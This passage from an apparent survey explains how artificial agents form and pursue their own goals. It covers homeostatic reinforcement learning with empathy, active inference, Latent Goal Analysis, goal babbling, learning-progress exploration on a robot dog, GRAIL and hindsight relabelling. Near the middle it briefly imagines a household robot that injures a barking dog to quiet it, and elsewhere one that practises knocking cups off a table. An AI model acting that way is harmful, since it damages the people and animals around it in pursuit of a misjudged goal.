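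| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, whatever the Partner's state |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner was Low |

Both agents survived for long periods only in the last two conditions. When a Possessor with High energy passes food instead of eating it, it has a 0.1 chance of going Low, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. If the Partner is Low and its drive counts at half weight, the food also lowers the combined drive by about 1.47. Without the coupling, passing food only raises the Possessor's expected drive, so it has no reason to do so even when it observes that the Partner is hungry.

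The Possessor had no incentive to prevent the episode from ending. If rewards stop at that point, its return is the same as if its own drive had stayed at the final level forever, so a well-fed Possessor loses nothing when its Partner starves.

Yoshida and Man repeated the experiment in a corridor of five positions, with the food at one end and the Partner at the other. Energy was now a continuous number that fell by 0.003 per step and rose by 0.1 with each meal. In one version the Possessor could not read the Partner's energy directly, but each agent displayed five numbers, a stand-in for a facial expression, that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor learned to work out its energy from its own display and then applied the same method to the Partner's display.

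With observation alone, the pair survived an average of about 350 steps. A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would last 333, so the Possessor gave it little or no help. With coupling alone, the average was 2,147 steps. With both, it was 2,625 when the policy received the raw display and 2,812 when it received the decoded energy. The uncertainty was large, roughly 370 to 560 steps either way. The pair also survived more than 1,000 steps in the coupled conditions with an untrained decoder, which Yoshida and Man could not fully explain.

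In a third setting, both agents could move around an open field, but accidents occasionally immobilised one of them. With affective empathy, an agent learned to fetch food for its immobilised partner and get it moving again.

Yoshida and Man describe this as the emergence of prosocial behaviour. The claim needs some qualification, because they wrote concern for the Partner into the drive and chose its weight. The agents learned how to help and, in the full condition, when to help.

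### Active inference

Active inference describes this kind of behaviour without a reward. It comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things act to avoid surprising states. An active-inference agent has a model of what causes its observations and a probability distribution over the observations it expects. Its goals are the observations that this distribution makes highly probable. An agent that expects to feel 20 degrees is "surprised" by 12 degrees and can reduce the surprise by turning on the heating.

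Surprise here means −ln p, where p is the probability the agent assigns to what it observes. Computing this directly is often too hard, so the agent minimises variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise.

Keramati and Gutkin show that surprise and drive can be the same thing. Let the probability of an internal state be proportional to e^(−D). Then

−ln p(H) = D(H) + a constant

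The constant cancels when the agent subtracts one drive from another. If the drive is a squared distance, the distribution is a bell curve with its peak at the set point, and a narrower curve means a more pressing need. In their first experiment, Yoshida and Man set each drive to the negative logarithm of a state's desirability. Desirabilities of 0.95 for High energy and 0.05 for Low energy gave drives of 0.05 and 3.0.

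The two approaches use these numbers differently to choose actions. A homeostatic learner computes a reward and learns from it. In active inference, the agent infers which actions will bring about the expected observations, so it needs no separate reward. Most planning versions of active inference also assign value to actions that reduce uncertainty. An agent that doesn't know which of two caves contains water therefore has a reason to look, apart from the benefit of drinking. For a homeostatic learner, looking is worthwhile only if it leads to a drink later, so the designer may need to add a separate bonus for exploration.

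The first reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's paper, writing "as the author of the free energy principle", found it "a little self-evident" that reinforcement learning could regulate a body. The reviewer thought it was harder to explain why homeostasis should give rise to such control. The reviewer also objected that a theory of what animals ought to do should not contain arbitrary parameters such as m, n and the discount factor. This criticism is fair, but active inference has a similar problem, because something has to determine which observations the agent expects.

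The agent could learn its preferences. Since they are probabilities, it can estimate them from experience by giving more weight to frequent observations. An agent that has spent most of its life at 18 degrees would come to expect that temperature and act to maintain it. Robohub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* describes SMiRL, which applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by training an agent to minimise surprise. In its example, an agent exposed to random weather can make its observations more predictable by building a house.

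An agent with bodily needs is at risk if it learns its preferences only from how often it experiences each state. An agent that had been hungry for most of its life would come to expect hunger and might stop looking for food. A designer who wants the agent to survive therefore has to keep some preferences fixed or make them change very slowly.

### Who chooses the set point?

One objection to homeostatic reinforcement learning is that the set points are specified in advance. Keramati and Gutkin attribute animals' set points to evolution, but in a simulation a programmer chooses them, along with which variables exist and how food affects those variables.

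One reply is that a body may not need a set point. According to "settling point" theories, a stable body weight is the level at which opposing processes balance, much as the room's temperature settled at 18.5 degrees between the penalties for fuel and complaints. Keramati and Gutkin answer that a drive function whose minimum is the settling point can describe such a system, so the mathematics stays the same. In a simulation, a designer still has to choose the opposing processes.

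The set point leaves most of the behaviour open. The designer gave the four-legged animal a set point of two zeros, which specified what its body should be like. From these, its metabolism and its surroundings, the animal learned which outcomes in the world would keep its body that way. It learned to walk, to tell which colour it needed and to stop eating when it had enough. Its liking for a red ball could reverse within a few meals, whereas the corridor agent of Georgeon and Sakellariou had a fixed liking for each interaction.

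An agent can also act as though its set point had shifted when the stored value hasn't changed. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus, T, to the reward for eating it. With a squared drive, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, where K is the energy in a meal. In the earlier example, where K is 4, a bonus of 16 would make the agent behave as though its set point were 12 instead of 10. In their simulations, hungry agents given ordinary food returned to the set point, but those given tasty food ended up above it. They leave set points whose stored value changes with experience for future work, and suggest that these might help explain drug tolerance and obesity.

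In more recent work, designers still choose the variables that agents regulate. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a 2026 press release, describes a virtual world called EVAAA in which agents regulate satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage. They earn reward for keeping these variables within viable ranges and are then tested in conditions they did not meet during training. The researchers, who include Friston, want an agent's internal state to influence its attention and learning as well as its reward. They also ask how such needs should be balanced against goals that people set. Their example is a planetary rover that suspends its work when its battery runs low, because it needs power to complete the mission.

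A theory based on regulated variables explains little about behavior that doesn't serve a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin give novelty as an example. An animal may approach an unfamiliar object even when it is fed, watered and warm, and their theory includes no drive that this would reduce.

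## Learning to reach from a reward for salient sights

Rolf and Asada wanted to know how an agent that starts with no goals could form some. They used a method they call Latent Goal Analysis to look for a goal hidden ("latent") in a reward. They gave a simulated robot arm a reward that measured how much there was to see in one glance. This is roughly like rewarding a well-fed animal for the information it gathers when it walks over to an unfamiliar object. The arm learned to reach for objects, although nobody had set it that task.

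They chose reward by ruling out the other two signals used in machine learning. A teacher could supply correct goals, but then the agent would not be forming them itself. An agent can use the statistics of what it senses to learn what usually happens, but not what is worth having. A reward carries a value, even if a primitive one.

### Detecting one's own effects

An agent can compare the effects of its actions with its goal only if it expresses both in the same terms. A robot that locates a ball in its camera image but knows its hand only as a set of joint angles must work out where those angles put the hand in the image. Rolf and Asada call this self-detection, and they use the term for detecting any effect of an action that matters to a goal. For example, someone who asks for a sandwich has to be able to notice whether it arrives. They argue that an agent must learn self-detection and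 its goals together because it has to compare its effects with those goals.

An agent can learn to predict the effects of its actions without having a goal. In *Learning Low-Level Causal Relations using a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2024), an arm makes random movements and a network learns to predict the state that follows. But predictions about the hand and a nearby object do not determine which of the two should matter for a goal. In Latent Goal Analysis, the reward determines this.

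### Reward as a distance

Rolf and Asada write the reward for taking an action a in a context c as

r(c,a) = −||h(c) − f(a)||² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

- The context c is what the agent perceives before it acts.
- h(c) is the goal that the agent detects in the context, such as the position of an object.
- f(a) is the outcome of the action, such as the position of the hand. The function f is the agent's self-detection.
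- ||h(c) − f(a)||² is the squared distance between goal and outcome. It has a minus sign because a shorter distance earns more.
- e_c(c) is the part of the reward that depends only on the context.
- e_a(a) is the part that depends only on the action, such as the effort it takes.

Suppose a motor slides a hand 2 cm along a rail with each turn, and an object lies 6 cm from the start. Then h(c) is 6 and f(a) is 2a, where a is the number of turns. The room is bright, which adds 5 to the reward whatever the agent does, and each turn subtracts 1.

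| Turns | Hand at | −(distance)² | e_c | e_a | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cm | −16 | +5 | −1 | −12 |
| 2 | 4 cm | −4 | +5 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 cm | 0 | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| 4 | 8 cm | −4 | +5 | −4 | −3 |

Three turns is the best choice here, and it would also be the best in a dark room, because e_c raises or lowers every row equally. The effort term e_a is more useful for an arm with many joints, where several postures put the hand on the object and some require less effort.

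### Working backwards from the reward

A designer who knows the goal can use this formula to calculate a reward. Rolf and Asada instead ask whether an agent that observes only contexts, actions and rewards can recover h and f. They prove that some h and f always exist.

The rail shows how the proof works. Leave out the lighting and the effort, and let c be the object's position. Multiplying out −(c − 2a)² gives

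r = −c² + 4ca − 4a²

Only the middle term links the object to the action. Now suppose the agent doesn't know the scales, so that h(c) = Hc and f(a) = Ma for some unknown numbers H and M. Then

−(Hc − Ma)² = −H²c² + 2HM·ca − M²a²

The two middle terms match if HM = 2. Any mismatch in the other terms depends only on c or only on a, so e_c and e_a can absorb it.

In the general proof, lists of features (such as the powers of each coordinate) replace the single numbers c and a. With enough features, a weighted sum of their products can approximate any continuous reward function as closely as one likes. The weights that link context features to action features form a matrix, K. The proof splits K into two matrices, H and M, such that HᵀM = K, which is possible for every matrix. The leftovers again go into e_c and e_a. The same steps work for a value function, which gives expected future reward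 instead of immediate reward.

There are infinitely many ways to split K, and they give different goals. On the rail, H = 1 and M = 2 gives a goal of 6 for an object at 6 cm. H = 2 and M = 1 also works if e_c is 3c² and e_a is −3a². The goal is then 12, but the best action is still three turns of the motor, which now has an outcome of 3. An agent that tried to match its outcome to this goal would turn the motor 12 times and move the hand to 24 cm. Rolf and Asada therefore choose the split that makes e_c and e_a as small as possible. Here that is H = 1 and M = 2, which makes both zero.

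To learn the split from data, the method first fits the weights to recorded rewards. It then applies singular value decomposition to K, which breaks the matrix into components ranked by size. The largest few components become the axes of the goal space, so that space contains only what affects the reward most. Finally, the method adjusts the scales in small, repeated steps to keep the leftovers small.

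### Choosing news for visitors

Rolf and Asada first tried this on a task with an obvious reward. They used records of about 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page on one day in October 2011. Each record held 116 yes-or-no features of the visitor, which of 49 news teasers was on display, and whether the visitor clicked on it. The visitor was the context, the teaser was the action, and a click earned a reward of 1.

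In this setting, the goal is a point that represents the visitor's interests, and the outcome is a point that represents the article. The visitor is likely to click when the two points are close. A website must choose a teaser quickly, so it helps to describe each visitor and article with a few numbers.

The experimenters scored each method by how often its choices matched teasers visitors had clicked, relative to choosing at random. Latent Goal Analysis scored above 2.25 with five components and above 2.3 with more. The standard method, which multiplies visitor and article coordinates instead of measuring a distance, needed eight components to pass 2.15 and hardly improved with more.

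Latent Goal Analysis scored 2.06 with no goal components, achieving about four-fifths of its full gain over random choice, because e_a recorded that some articles were popular with everyone. With at least one component, it did equally well with or without e_a, so the distance can represent popularity too. The learned goals compressed the reward well, but nobody could check whether they corresponded to topics, because Yahoo had anonymised the visitors' features and the articles.

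### A reward for having a lot to see

The other experiment used a simulated arm with three joints and an object that moved around the scene. Each action specified three joint angles. After each action, a program drew the arm and the object as a 48-by-48-pixel image and computed its saliency, or how much each part stands out from its surroundings. It then blurred the saliency map so that each point summed up a wide region, about as much as the agent could see at once. The reward was the highest value on the blurred map.

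Looking at either the hand or the object earned a reward, which was highest when the two were close enough to fit in one view.

Rolf and Asada gave the arm a context of six numbers rather than raw pixels: two for the object's position, two for the hand's previous position and two of pure noise. The arm had to discover which of these mattered. It also had to learn, from the reward alone, where its joint angles put the hand.

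Latent Goal Analysis supplies goals but does not choose actions, so the arm also needs an inverse model, which converts a desired hand position into joint angles.

### Goal babbling

One way to learn an inverse model is motor babbling, in which a robot tries random joint angles and records where its hand goes. *Towards Bio-Inspired Robotic Trajectory Planning via Self-Supervised RNN* (2025) still trains its models this way. However, a robot with many joints has too many postures to try. It may also learn a wrong answer from correct examples. For example, an arm with two 50 cm segments can put its hand 50 cm in front of the shoulder with the elbow bent up or down. If the learner averages the two postures, the arm is straight and the hand is 100 cm away.

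Rolf, Steil and Gienger (2010) proposed in *Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics* that the robot should instead learn to reach by trying to reach. They cited evidence that infants attempt goal-directed arm movements within days of birth, long before they succeed. The robot starts with a poor inverse model that keeps it near a comfortable "home posture". It picks a target, moves towards it and usually misses. It then learns from the postures it passed through and where each one actually put its hand, and tries again with small variations.

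The robot gives an example more weight if the hand moved in the intended direction, and if a small change in the joints moved the hand a long way. This weighting lets it choose among the conflicting postures. If the robot aims along a straight line but its hand loops back to where it started, the hand moved the wrong way for at least part of the loop, and that part gets less weight. A robot that moves at random has no intended direction, so it cannot make this check.

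In simulations by Rolf and colleagues, a one-metre arm with 50 joints could control the height of its hand to within about 2 cm after 10,000 rounds of practice. A simulated Honda humanoid also learned by this method to move its right hand to targets in a 20 cm cube. Learning could get stuck if the home posture was so close to the joint limits that small improvements were impossible.

The designers had specified the range of targets in these experiments. In the saliency experiment, the agent had to learn its targets while it practised reaching them:

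1. The agent turns the context into a goal, using its current estimate of h.
2. The inverse model proposes joint angles for that goal, and the agent adds some random variation.
3. The arm moves, and the agent receives the saliency reward.
4. The agent adjusts h, f, e_c and e_a to predict that reward better. It also shrinks e_c and e_a a little each time, so that the distance has to explain as much of the reward as possible.
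5. The agent uses f to estimate what the action achieved, and the inverse model learns that these joint angles lead there.

Rolf and Asada ran this five times, with a million actions each time. The learned goal came to represent the object's position with an error of about 0.05, where 1 would mean that it contained no information about the position. The learned outcome came to represent the hand's position with an error of about 0.2. They say this explains 80% of the variance in the hand's position, but the unexplained share is the square of the error, which is only about 4%.

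With the random variation switched off, the hand touched the object every time. It touched nearby objects with its inner part and distant ones with its outer part, whereas an engineer would normally choose one fixed point on the hand for every reach.

### Every reward has a latent goal

The proof is so general that it weakens the argument for calling these goals. If every reward contains a latent goal, finding one cannot show that an agent has a goal.

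A reward with no target makes this clear. Suppose the agent on the rail earns 4ca, so that with an object at 6 cm every turn of the motor earns another 24 points. By Rolf and Asada's own definition this is mere improvement and not a goal. But the reward still fits their formula:

4ca = −2(c − a)² + 2c² + 2a²

This split also keeps the leftovers smallest. The agent "achieves" the latent goal at six turns, for 144 points, but a seventh turn raises the total to 168. Rolf and Asada deny that the standard news recommender represents goals, since its score has no upper limit, but their own method would find goals in that recommender's reward too.

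A stricter test would measure the leftover terms, e_c and e_a. The reward peaks where the outcome matches the goal if these terms are close to zero, as on the original rail, but if they are large, the goal may be an artefact of the algebra.

It also matters whether the agent uses the goal. Rolf and Crook, in *What if*, distinguish a goal that an observer uses to explain behaviour from one that an agent represents internally to steer it. The arm has the internal kind, since it feeds the learned goal into its inverse model and uses it for practice. The news recommender is less clear. It can choose articles with the distance formula or with the full table of weights. If it keeps every component, the choices are identical, so it seems odd that rewriting the calculation could give the program a goal.

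*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) starts from the kind of goal an observer attributes to an agent. Its agents follow rules and have no goals, but they can discover that their behaviour could be explained as if they had goals. If an agent then used this explanation to choose its actions, it would have turned the explanation into an internal goal.

Another objection is that the saliency reward was less neutral than it sounds. In a scene with one hand and one object, a reward for seeing a lot at once is close to a reward for bringing the hand to the object. The designers also chose the width of the view, extracted the two positions from the image and gave the goal space two dimensions. Still, the arm learned what to reach for and how to reach it from a reward that was a single number, which is a substantial achievement. The reward function stayed the same even though the arm's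 target changed whenever the object moved.

### Beyond a single action

In both experiments, the agent gets its whole reward after one action. The cup robot gets no reward until it has crossed the house, so there is no immediate reward to analyse in the hallway. Rolf and Asada reply that their algebra also works on a value function, but they leave learning that function to another part of the agent. Even with a perfect value function, the latent goal in the hallway would be the best result of the next action, such as facing the kitchen, which is closer to a subgoal than to the final goal of a cup on the table.

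The formula is also limited because f depends only on the action. This suits the arm, since a set of joint angles puts the hand in the same place wherever it started. But where a wheeled robot ends up after driving forward one metre depends on where it started. For this robot, f could represent only a change of position, so the goal would have to be something like "one metre to the left" and would change after every move.

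Later work develops parts of the method. Rolf and Asada (2015), in *Latent Goal Analysis for Dimension Reduction in Reinforcement Learning*, explored its use for compression. In Rayyes and Steil's *Goal Babbling with Direction Sampling*, the robot generates practice targets along randomly chosen directions, so they don't have to be listed in advance.

Rolf and Crook suggest that a robot with a value function could form new goals by predicting which states would be valuable, including states it has never experienced. A household robot with nothing to do might predict that a cake would make its owner happy and decide to bake one, a goal that takes many actions to reach. They have not built such a robot, and they point out that it could badly misjudge a new situation. For example, a robot that noticed its owner's annoyance at a barking dog might injure the dog to keep it quiet.

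*Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* uses an approach that Rolf and Asada had rejected. A network first learns a compact description of observed changes in the world, without any reward. The robot then picks points in that description as goals to practise. In simple simulated scenes with one object, this worked as well as a hand-designed goal space. Rolf and Asada were right that the statistics of observations cannot show which outcomes are worth having, but a robot can practise without knowing that. It still needs a rule for choosing among the possible goals. In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, Baranes and Oudeyer (2012) based theirs on how fast the robot was improving.

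## A robot that chooses activities by how fast it is learning

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues at a Sony laboratory in Paris proposed that a robot should choose activities by learning progress, the rate at which its errors on an activity fall. Learning progress is an intrinsic motivation, a reward that an agent computes from its own learning or experience and not from success at an outside task. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) compares it to the drives for food and warmth. Unlike the bodily needs in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, it gives a robot a reason to explore even when those needs are met.

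### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy that it could bite and another that it could bash with its leg. The robot could not walk. About once a second, it chose an action by setting up to five numbers:

- the sideways and up-and-down angles of its head;
- the strength and angle of a bash;
- how deeply it crouched to bite.

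It could also leave out the bash or the bite and just look. A bite always went in the direction the head was facing.

After each action, three sensors each gave a reading of 0 or 1. The first detected whether the robot could see a toy, which it recognised by a black-and-white tag. The second detected whether it had something in its mouth, and the third detected whether something was swinging in front of its head. People walking past could also set off the third sensor. The robot started with no information about how its actions affected these readings. To detect a successful bash, for example, it had to hit the toy while looking at it. A robot that acted at random would rarely get any response from the toys.

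The robot had to predict its next three readings from its current readings and the action it was about to take. It did this by finding the most similar experience in its memory and predicting the same result. It then chose actions as follows:

1. At first, all its experiences belong to one region. When a region contains 250 experiences, the program cuts it in two along one of the eight inputs, such as the angle of the head. It picks the cut that makes the results within each half as similar as possible.
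2. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
3. The learning progress of a region is its average error 15 experiences ago minus its average error now. Each average covers about 25 predictions.
4. The robot considers a sample of possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the action whose region has the highest learning progress. About a third of the time, it acts at random instead.

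### The trap of seeking surprise

Suppose the robot has three regions. In the first, it has mastered looking at an empty part of the mat. In the second, it is getting better at predicting its bites. In the third, it cannot predict when people will walk past.

| Activity | Average error before | Average error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the empty mat | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
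| Biting | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Watching for passers-by | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A robot that seeks surprise would choose the activity with the largest error. It would watch for passers-by forever, because they never become predictable. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *The Playground Experiment*, give the example of a robot that stares for hours at a television showing only "snow". A robot that seeks the smallest error would keep looking at the empty mat. A robot that seeks learning progress would choose biting at first. If the error for biting levels off at 0.05, learning progress drops to zero and the robot moves on to something else.

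The robot needs the regions so that it compares its errors in similar situations. Without them, it would compare its current error with its error a moment ago, even if it had been doing something different. Turning from the passers-by to the empty mat would cut its error from 0.50 to 0.02, which would register as a gain of 0.48 even though the robot had learned nothing. In front of the television, such a robot could get stuck opening and closing its eyes, because its error would drop each time it closed them.

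Averaging the errors makes the robot less likely to mistake luck for learning, but it can still do so. If each prediction about passers-by is as likely to be right as wrong, chance alone typically moves the measured progress up or down by about 0.1.

Oudeyer and colleagues tested the method with an activity whose outcome was random. A simulated wheeled robot tried to predict its distance from a toy that responded to sounds the robot made. Low sounds made the toy move at random, mid-range sounds made it stop, and high sounds made it jump to the robot. After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on high sounds, which made the distance easy to predict. It then switched to mid-range sounds, where the distance depended on how it turned its own wheels. It rarely made low sounds. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the effects of mid-range sounds about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that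 acted at random.

### What the robot dog did

In one run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot dog went through these stages:

1. It tried everything about equally often and seldom saw a toy.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and just moved its head around.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It bashed without looking at either toy in particular.
5. It looked around one of the toys, which moved in and out of its view.
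6. It concentrated on biting the toy that it could bite, and often succeeded.
7. It concentrated on bashing the other toy, and often hit it.

A run on the real robot took most of a day, so the experimenters did only a few. To collect statistics, they recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model to simulate how the mat and toys responded, and ran the same learning program on the model 200 times.

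| What happened | Share of 200 simulated runs |
|---|---|
| The robot had a period of frequent successful bites | 100% |
| The robot had a period of frequent successful bashes | 78% |
| It concentrated on biting before bashing | 92% |
| It bit in the wrong places before biting the right toy | 93% |
| It bashed in the wrong places before bashing the right toy | 57% |
| It started with looking, and aimed both actions badly before aiming them well | 34% |

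The usual order matches the number of settings the robot has to learn about. Looking involves two, biting three and bashing four. Some runs departed from this order, and in one the robot concentrated on bashing the right toy first. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this variety to that of infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit.

Only a third of the runs followed the whole sequence, so it is a tendency and not a fixed programme of development. The evidence that the robot reliably learns to bite the toy is much stronger. All 200 runs used the same model of one mat, so they differed because of the learning program and not because of different toys or rooms. The 2004 paper reports that at times the real robot aimed the right action at the right toy 30 times as often as it would have by chance.

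The robot had no goal of biting the toy in Rolf and Asada's sense, because it did not store the outcome "toy in mouth" or check whether it had reached it. It only sought to reduce its errors, which Rolf and Asada would class as mere improvement. It would lose interest in biting once it could predict its bites, even if it was still biting successfully, though an observer who saw only the sixth stage would naturally say that it wanted to bite the toy. Oudeyer and colleagues regard it as an open question whether goals can emerge from a system like this.

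The robot looked only one action ahead. A walking robot that chose actions this way would have no reason to cross a dull stretch of floor to reach an interesting toy. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could solve this problem by also counting future learning progress, but they left it out to keep the experiment easy to interpret.

### Choosing goals instead of actions

A robot that explores its actions can waste time learning many ways to do the same thing. Baranes and Oudeyer give the example of a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward instead of learning to push it in ten directions. Their robot therefore chooses an outcome first, such as a position for its hand, and then tries to reach it. They measure its learning progress by how much better it gets at reaching its goals, rather than by how well it predicts what its actions will do.

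After each attempt, the robot rates its own competence:

C = −(final distance from the goal) / (starting distance from the goal)

The best score is 0, and the worst is −1, which the robot gets if its hand ends up no closer to the goal than it started. If the hand starts 40 cm from the goal and stops 10 cm short, the score is −0.25.

The robot divides its goal space into regions, much as the robot dog divided its experiences. To measure the interest of a region, it takes its latest attempts there, adds up the scores in the older half and in the newer half, and divides the difference between the two sums by the number of attempts. Suppose the last four scores in one region are −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. The halves add up to −1.4 and −0.6, so the interest is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. The interest is zero in a region where the robot always scores 0, and also in a region that is out of reach, where it scores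 −0.7 every time.

The robot ignores the sign of the difference, so a region also becomes interesting when the robot gets worse there. For example, if part of its arm breaks, it will go back to goals it used to reach easily.

Typically, 70% of the time, the robot picks a region with a probability that depends on the region's interest and sets a random goal there. Another 20% of the time, it picks a goal from anywhere in the goal space. In the remaining 10% of cases, it picks an interesting region and sets a goal near the one it did worst on.

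Baranes and Oudeyer tried this on a simulated arm with 15 joints and a total length of 50 units. The arm could choose goals anywhere in a rectangle of 150 by 300 units but could reach less than a ninth of it, and it had to discover this for itself. To help, they counted every position the hand passed through as a goal it had reached, and they returned the arm to a rest position after each attempt.

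Over 30,000 small movements, the arm first chose goals near its rest position, then aimed almost entirely at places it couldn't reach. Each large region there included a sliver of reachable space at its edge, so the region's average score was good at first. The average fell as the arm failed elsewhere in the region, and the arm rated the region as interesting because of this decline. The failures also gave it the data to separate what it could reach from what it couldn't, and after that it set most of its goals within reach. Its competence then spread outwards from the rest position.

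Baranes and Oudeyer also applied the method to a four-legged robot whose gait had 24 adjustable settings and to an arm that placed the float of a fishing rod on water. They report that choosing goals by progress was significantly more efficient than choosing them at random.

Unlike the robot dog, these robots have goals in the full sense, because they represent an outcome, choose to pursue it and score their own success. Researchers call such agents autotelic.

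### Tools and unplanned discoveries

Some skills are too hard to practise directly. Suppose a robot needs a rake to pull in a ball that is out of reach. If it practises only that, it will almost never succeed by accident, so it will get almost no reward to learn from. Rewarding it for bringing its hand closer to the ball could even mislead it, because it may have to move away from the ball to pick up the rake. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017), a study of robot tool use, Forestier and colleagues argue that infants get round this problem without aiming for the final skill, because what they learn by pursuing one goal often helps them reach a harder one. A robot that first practises moving its hand, then moving the rake, will learn much more easily what the rake does to a ball.

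Choosing goals by progress helps with this, because the robot moves on from each goal as it masters it. But someone still has to put the rake and the ball in its goal space. Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2016), in *GRAIL*, describe a robot controller that finds its goals as it goes along. Suppose the robot's hand happens to touch a ball and the ball lights up. The controller does the following:

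1. It detects that something in its surroundings has changed.
2. It stores the change as a goal.
3. It later chooses among its stored goals by an intrinsic motivation based on its competence at them.
4. It assigns part of its computing resources to the chosen goal.
5. It checks whether it has reached the goal, and if so, gives itself a signal to learn from.

Baranes and Oudeyer's arm started with a rectangle of candidate goals, most of them impossible. A robot with GRAIL stores as goals only events that it has seen happen. Some of those events may have nothing to do with the robot, such as a light that somebody else switched on. Its competence at such a goal would not improve, so it would have little reason to keep trying.

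Santucci and colleagues tested GRAIL on a simulated iCub, a humanoid robot, in four reaching scenarios. According to *Intrinsic motivation and episodic memories* (Schillaci, 2021), the robot had a few rounded objects in front of it and stored its camera input and goals as binary images, in which every pixel is either 0 or 1. Changes are easy to detect in a scene like that, but in a real kitchen a passing shadow could alter thousands of pixels, and the robot would need a way to avoid storing every shadow as a goal.

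More recent work has tried to combine these abilities in a single system. In *H-GRAIL*, Baldassarre and Santucci (2025) describe a successor meant to discover interesting states, set them as goals, and learn both the skills it needs and an order in which to learn them. *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots* (2025) gives the reason: most earlier systems dealt with one problem in isolation, and even those that combined several could not handle the full range of problems a robot faces when it learns without a fixed list of tasks. Other researchers have had neural networks practise self-chosen goals in simulated worlds.

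In *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, Nguyen (2024) uses learning progress to let a robot choose which task to practise, whether to explore alone or ask for a demonstration, and which tutor to ask. She reports that such a robot learns faster from fewer demonstrations and copes better with poor tutors.

### How much the designer still chose

The designers gave the robot dog a biting movement, a mouth sensor and a toy it could bite, though nobody told it to bite the toy. They tagged the toys to make them easy to see, and made each action last long enough for the toys to come to rest, so the robot never had to remember what it had just done. The robot had only three readings to predict, so there were few things it could become interested in.

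Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this setting was simple and see a difficulty in moving to richer ones. A robot that predicts both a mouth sensor's reading and a whole camera image would have to decide whether a drop in error on one is worth more than a similar drop on the other.

A robot can learn some of these features itself, as one did in simple scenes in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*. GRAIL also builds its own list of goals, although its designers defined a goal as a change in an image.

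The designers had less influence over the regions. They wrote the rule for making cuts, but the robot's experience determined where the cuts went. In the experiment with sounds, the robot had no information distinguishing the pitch of a sound from the speed of a wheel, yet it made its first cut at a pitch of 0.35, close to a real boundary at 0.34. The rule still affected the robot's behavior, because the robot couldn't prefer one activity to another until it had collected the 250 experiences needed for the first cut.

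The objection is most convincing about the robot dog's motive. Its designers programmed it to seek learning progress, and no experience could change that. Experience did change which activities it pursued, whereas Connell's can-collecting arm would have needed rewiring to pursue different ones.

Learning progress also doesn't measure whether a skill is useful. A household robot that is improving fastest at knocking cups off the table would favour practising that over fetching them. Oudeyer and colleagues do not think such a drive could be the only motive in a child's development, and they suggest that a robot could combine it with other rewards, each with its own weight. The designer would then have to choose the weights. People could also give the robot a purpose that narrows what it explores.

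## Agents that practise goals they have already reached or can imagine

A robot that has practised pushing a box to ten places on a table should learn to push it to an eleventh more quickly. A goal-conditioned policy makes this possible because what it learns about one target carries over to similar ones. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that combine such a policy with goals they set themselves.

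A goal can be defined as a compact description, such as the coordinates (30, 50) on a table, paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. The function might return 1 when the cup is within 2 cm of that point. If it measured the gripper's position instead of the cup's, the same coordinates would describe a different goal.

The agent then repeats this loop:

1. It observes its situation and picks a goal using its sampling rule.
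2. It acts, with the goal as an input to its policy, and stores each step in memory.
3. It takes a batch of past steps from memory and relabels some of them, which means replacing the goal it was pursuing with another one.
4. It works out the reward for each step using its own goal-achievement function.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more of that reward.
6. The agent updates its goal space, its achievement function and its sampling rule.

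The simplest sampling rule is to pick goals at random. Other rules favour goals that the agent reaches about half the time, on the theory that these are neither too easy nor too hard. Unlike rules based on learning progress, these rules can keep an agent practising goals whose outcome depends on chance.

Few agents learn every part of the loop. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when a designer has fixed the goal space and the achievement function. They count the game-playing program Agent57 as autotelic because it chooses how to weigh an outside reward against an intrinsic one, although its developers never describe that choice as a goal. Under this definition, the label depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. An experimenter could make an agent autotelic by moving a random goal generator into its code, without changing how it behaves.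 Asking which parts of the loop change with experience is more informative than asking whether an agent is autotelic.

### A missed push

The relabelling in step 3 comes from Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They compare it to a hockey player who misses the net on the right but can still learn from the shot, because it would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

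In one task, a simulated arm had to push a box to a target on a table. Suppose the target is 20 cm to the right of the box, and the arm receives a reward of 0 when the box is within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. The arm pushes too gently, and the box stops after 12 cm, which is 8 cm short of the target, so the reward is −1.

| Step | Box has moved | Reward if the goal is 20 cm | Reward if the goal is 12 cm |
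|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 9 cm | −1 | 0 |
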